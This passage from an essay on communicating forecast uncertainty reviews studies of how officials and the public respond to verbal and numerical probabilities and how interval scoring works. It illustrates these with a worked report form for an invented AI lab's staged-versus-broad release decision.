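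According to the same critique, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in 1976 with giving probabilities as percentages and grading its confidence in the sources with letters. The agency dropped the scheme but still used numerical odds in some later reports. In The Cipher Brief, a former analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the ICD 203 framework, and argues for broader bands. Broader bands would be easier to use, but they would hide even more of the difference between two release options.

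### How readers and forecasters respond to numbers

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers because they feared decision makers would find them too convincing. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials at two US military colleges. The officials read about hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. They were randomly assigned to see the chances in words or as percentages.

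At one college, 199 officials judged a single rescue mission. On a seven-point scale, their support for it averaged 5.33 when probabilities were given in words and 4.52 when they were given as percentages. Percentages also raised their support for waiting until they had more information, from 3.14 to 4.11. At the other college, 208 officials judged three kinds of mission, and percentages lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, percentages lowered support by 0.45 points.

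The results don't suggest that numbers make people reckless. It is less clear whether numbers make officials more cautious, partly because the two versions may not have meant the same thing. One version described harm to civilians as "unlikely", while the other gave it a 35% chance, and an earlier review found that people typically read "unlikely" as about 16%. Some of the extra caution may therefore have been a reasonable response to a higher stated risk, which is itself a reason to prefer numbers.

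Using numbers worked less well when people had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, officials and members of the public answered 35 questions about world affairs, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. Their estimates were further from 50%, by an average distance of 26 points compared with 19, and these more extreme estimates were often wrong. Among the more accurate half of the participants, there was no significant gap.

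This seems to conflict with the forecasting tournament, where rounding made every group less accurate on average. Differences in skill probably explain the conflict, since coarse terms can help overconfident judges by keeping them away from extreme probabilities.

Many of the lab's forecasters will probably be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true only 58% of the time. Answering 50% every time would have given a better Brier score on those statements, 0.25 instead of about 0.35. The bias was similar whether officials used words or numbers, so switching to words is unlikely to cure it. Two minutes of training reduced it significantly, so a lab could train its forecasters with little effort. The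 officials gave intuitive answers to surveys, and a team that spends weeks on a forecast may do better.

A lab might also worry that a regulator will trust it less if it admits uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people, who mostly predicted sports results for small cash prizes. After making a prediction, each person saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only the guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the experiments, people then chose which prediction to submit.

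Adding an interval to an adviser's guess made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose that guess over their own. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 experiments, though often too small to be statistically significant. In experiments described by the University of Cambridge, including one on the BBC News website, numerical ranges in news reports conveyed uncertainty while maintaining trust in the source.

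This is somewhat reassuring for a lab, but the intervals in the sports experiments surrounded a best guess about a quantity. No participant had to act on a lower and an upper probability with no best guess between them. The effect of the interval also didn't depend on whether the advice was good. In some experiments the advice was random, so the persuasiveness of a range is not evidence that it is well founded.

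Even people who trust a range may misread it. In three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range*, found that people differ substantially in the distribution they imagine behind a numerical range. Some might think the middle is most likely, while others treat every value as equally likely. The pattern was similar for ranges of outcomes and ranges of probabilities. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that people who are good with numbers made more accurate estimates from intervals, but were also more prone to infer a roughly even spread. Both readings are mistakes for a representor, which has no weights. A regulator who reads 4 to 12% as an even spread will average it to 8%, a figure the forecasters did not give.

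### Scoring an interval

Forecasters have more reason to report a range carefully if someone will later score it. Statisticians can score ranges for quantities that are eventually measured. Suppose the lab's forecaster gives an 80% interval of 20 to 60 days for the typical time that hospitals take to install an urgent fix. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true figure falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the true figure and the nearest end of the interval.

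If the answer is 66 days, the forecaster scores 40 for the width plus 10 × 6 for the miss, or 100. A colleague who gave 30 to 50 days would score 20 + 10 × 16 = 180. If the answer were 45 days, the first forecaster would score 40 and the colleague 20. The rule therefore rewards narrow intervals, but only if they usually contain the answer.

The factor of ten means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest 80% interval. Raising the upper end by one day always adds a one-point penalty, but it avoids a ten-point penalty if the true figure lies beyond the new end, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is above 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. The best interval therefore leaves a 10% chance outside each end, as an 80% interval should.

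The rule fails for lower and upper probabilities because we can observe whether an attack happens but not how probable it was. If a regulator applied the rule by counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, a forecaster who thought the chance was 7% would get the best expected score by reporting "0 to 0", which means the attack is impossible. A forecaster who thought it was 30% would do best by reporting "0 to 1", which rules nothing out. Other formulas avoid these absurd results, but the impossibility theorems show that no formula for scoring imprecise credences can do everything the Brier score does for single numbers.

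Named models avoid part of this problem. Each model gives an exact probability, so the regulator can calculate each model's Brier score over many questions. Models can also predict things that people measure. For example, the fast-repair and slow-repair models imply different installation times, which the regulator could check within months.

But no score can directly test the estimated difference between two options. If the lab chooses a staged release, nobody will find out whether a broad release would have led to an attack. The estimate that staging lowers the risk by 1 to 2 points depends on the models, and the regulator can test it only by testing the models' other predictions.

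### Ranges that are never wrong

Since ranges are hard to score, forecasters can use them to avoid blame. Someone who puts the chance of an attack at 5 to 90% won't look foolish whether or not it happens. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser describe a related practice called "elastic redefinition", in which analysts make vague judgements and reinterpret them once the outcome is known. They also tested whether people who had to give numbers would hedge more to protect themselves, and found that they hedged less. But nobody's career depended on those answers, so the result is weak evidence about a forecaster whose employer is about to launch a product.

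ODNI tells intelligence analysts that they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a wide range may be either a way to avoid a judgment or an honest account of poor evidence. A reviewer can tell which more easily if the forecaster has to give a reason for each end of the range. The 12% in the lab's forecast comes from a model in which hospitals are slow and rivals copy quickly. If someone raised the upper end to 30%, the reviewer could ask what would have to happen for 30% to be right.

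A lab can also exploit an honest range. It could tell customers that the risk of a broad release "may be as low as 4%", then tell legislators that a rival's similar release carries a risk of "up to 12%". Both statements would be true. If the regulator set an 8% limit, the lab could pass by quoting the lower end, and an opponent could block the release by quoting the upper end.

Readers may favor one end of a range without meaning to. *Seeing what you want to see* reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected the distribution they thought an ambiguous range represented. Skill with numbers and general reasoning ability didn't explain the effect, but it was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. This is good evidence for stating in plain words what a range means. Doing so would help less against a company that understands the range and quotes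 one end of it on purpose.

The regulator needs to choose which figures it will base its decision on before it sees the forecast. It could require, for instance, that a risk be below the limit under every model, or that the lab choose the safer option whenever all the models agree on which is safer. The lab would then gain nothing from emphasising one end of the range, but it would have a stronger motive to leave out an inconvenient model, so someone outside the company should be able to add models.

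### A filled-in report

The form below is a proposal, and its parts have different kinds of support. Experiments support explaining what a range means, and the tournament results support giving exact numbers for questions that resolve soon, at least from skilled forecasters. Arithmetic alone justifies subtracting within each model. The entries for omitted effects, the sign of the net effect and what would change the forecast draw on ideas from the climate and intelligence guidance, which rests more on professional judgement than on tests. None of the experiments tested whether boards or regulators make better decisions with a form like this one.

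| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a cyberattack that uses an AI model close the emergency departments of ten or more hospitals in the EU for at least 24 hours between 1 February 2027 and 31 January 2029? |
| How it resolves | By the published findings of the EU's cybersecurity agency. If it publishes none by July 2029, three experts named in advance decide by majority. |
| If the lab releases broadly | 4% (fast repair), 7% (slow repair), 12% (fast copying). Single estimate for scoring: 7.7%. |
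| If the lab releases in stages | 3% (fast repair), 5.5% (slow repair), 10% (fast copying). Single estimate for scoring: 6.2%. |
| Difference | Staging lowers the chance by 1 to 2 percentage points. |
| What the range covers | Three causal models. It is not a confidence interval or a spread of expert opinions. The single estimates weight the models equally for scoring only, and the forecasters don't claim that the models are equally likely. |
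| Resilience | Learning which model is right would move the single estimates by about 3 points (broad) and 2.5 points (staged), and the difference by about 0.3 points. A four-week survey of hospitals could test fast repair but couldn't separate slow repair from fast copying. |
| Effects left out | Jobs, concentration of power, how developers build later systems, and anything nobody has thought of. |
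| Sign of the net effect | Risk of this attack: lower with staging under every model. Attack risk and delayed benefits together, to January 2029: undetermined, from −0.5 to +1.5 units for staging. Later effects: undetermined, with no figure given. |
| What would change the forecast | If hospitals typically take more than 30 days to install urgent fixes, drop fast repair. If a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model before launch, recalculate everything, since staging would probably achieve less. |

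The entry on the net effect uses further invented values. Suppose the attack would do 100 units of harm, so that staging prevents 1 unit of expected harm if hospitals repair quickly, 1.5 units under slow repair and 2 units under fast copying. Staging also delays the AI model's benefits for everyone outside the scheme. That delay might lose 1.5 units under quick repair, 1 unit under slow repair and 0.5 under fast copying. The loss is largest under quick repair because the hospitals would have made good use of the AI model. The net value of staging is then −0.5, +0.5 or +1.5 units, respectively.

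The lab can use these figures to decide what to study. If a survey found that hospitals usually take more than 30 days to make repairs, the lab could rule out the fast-repair model, and staging would be better over the two years under both remaining models. The survey would take four weeks and could change the advice, though it would hardly change the estimate of how much staging lowers the risk of an attack.

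The forecasters give reasons but no number for the effects after January 2029. One reason for staging might be that institutions would have more time to adapt before rivals caught up. A reason against it might be that a few approved partners would gain a lead that others could never close. A lab could still produce a single figure for these effects, but the regulator should then ask which model it came from and whether a different model would reverse its sign.
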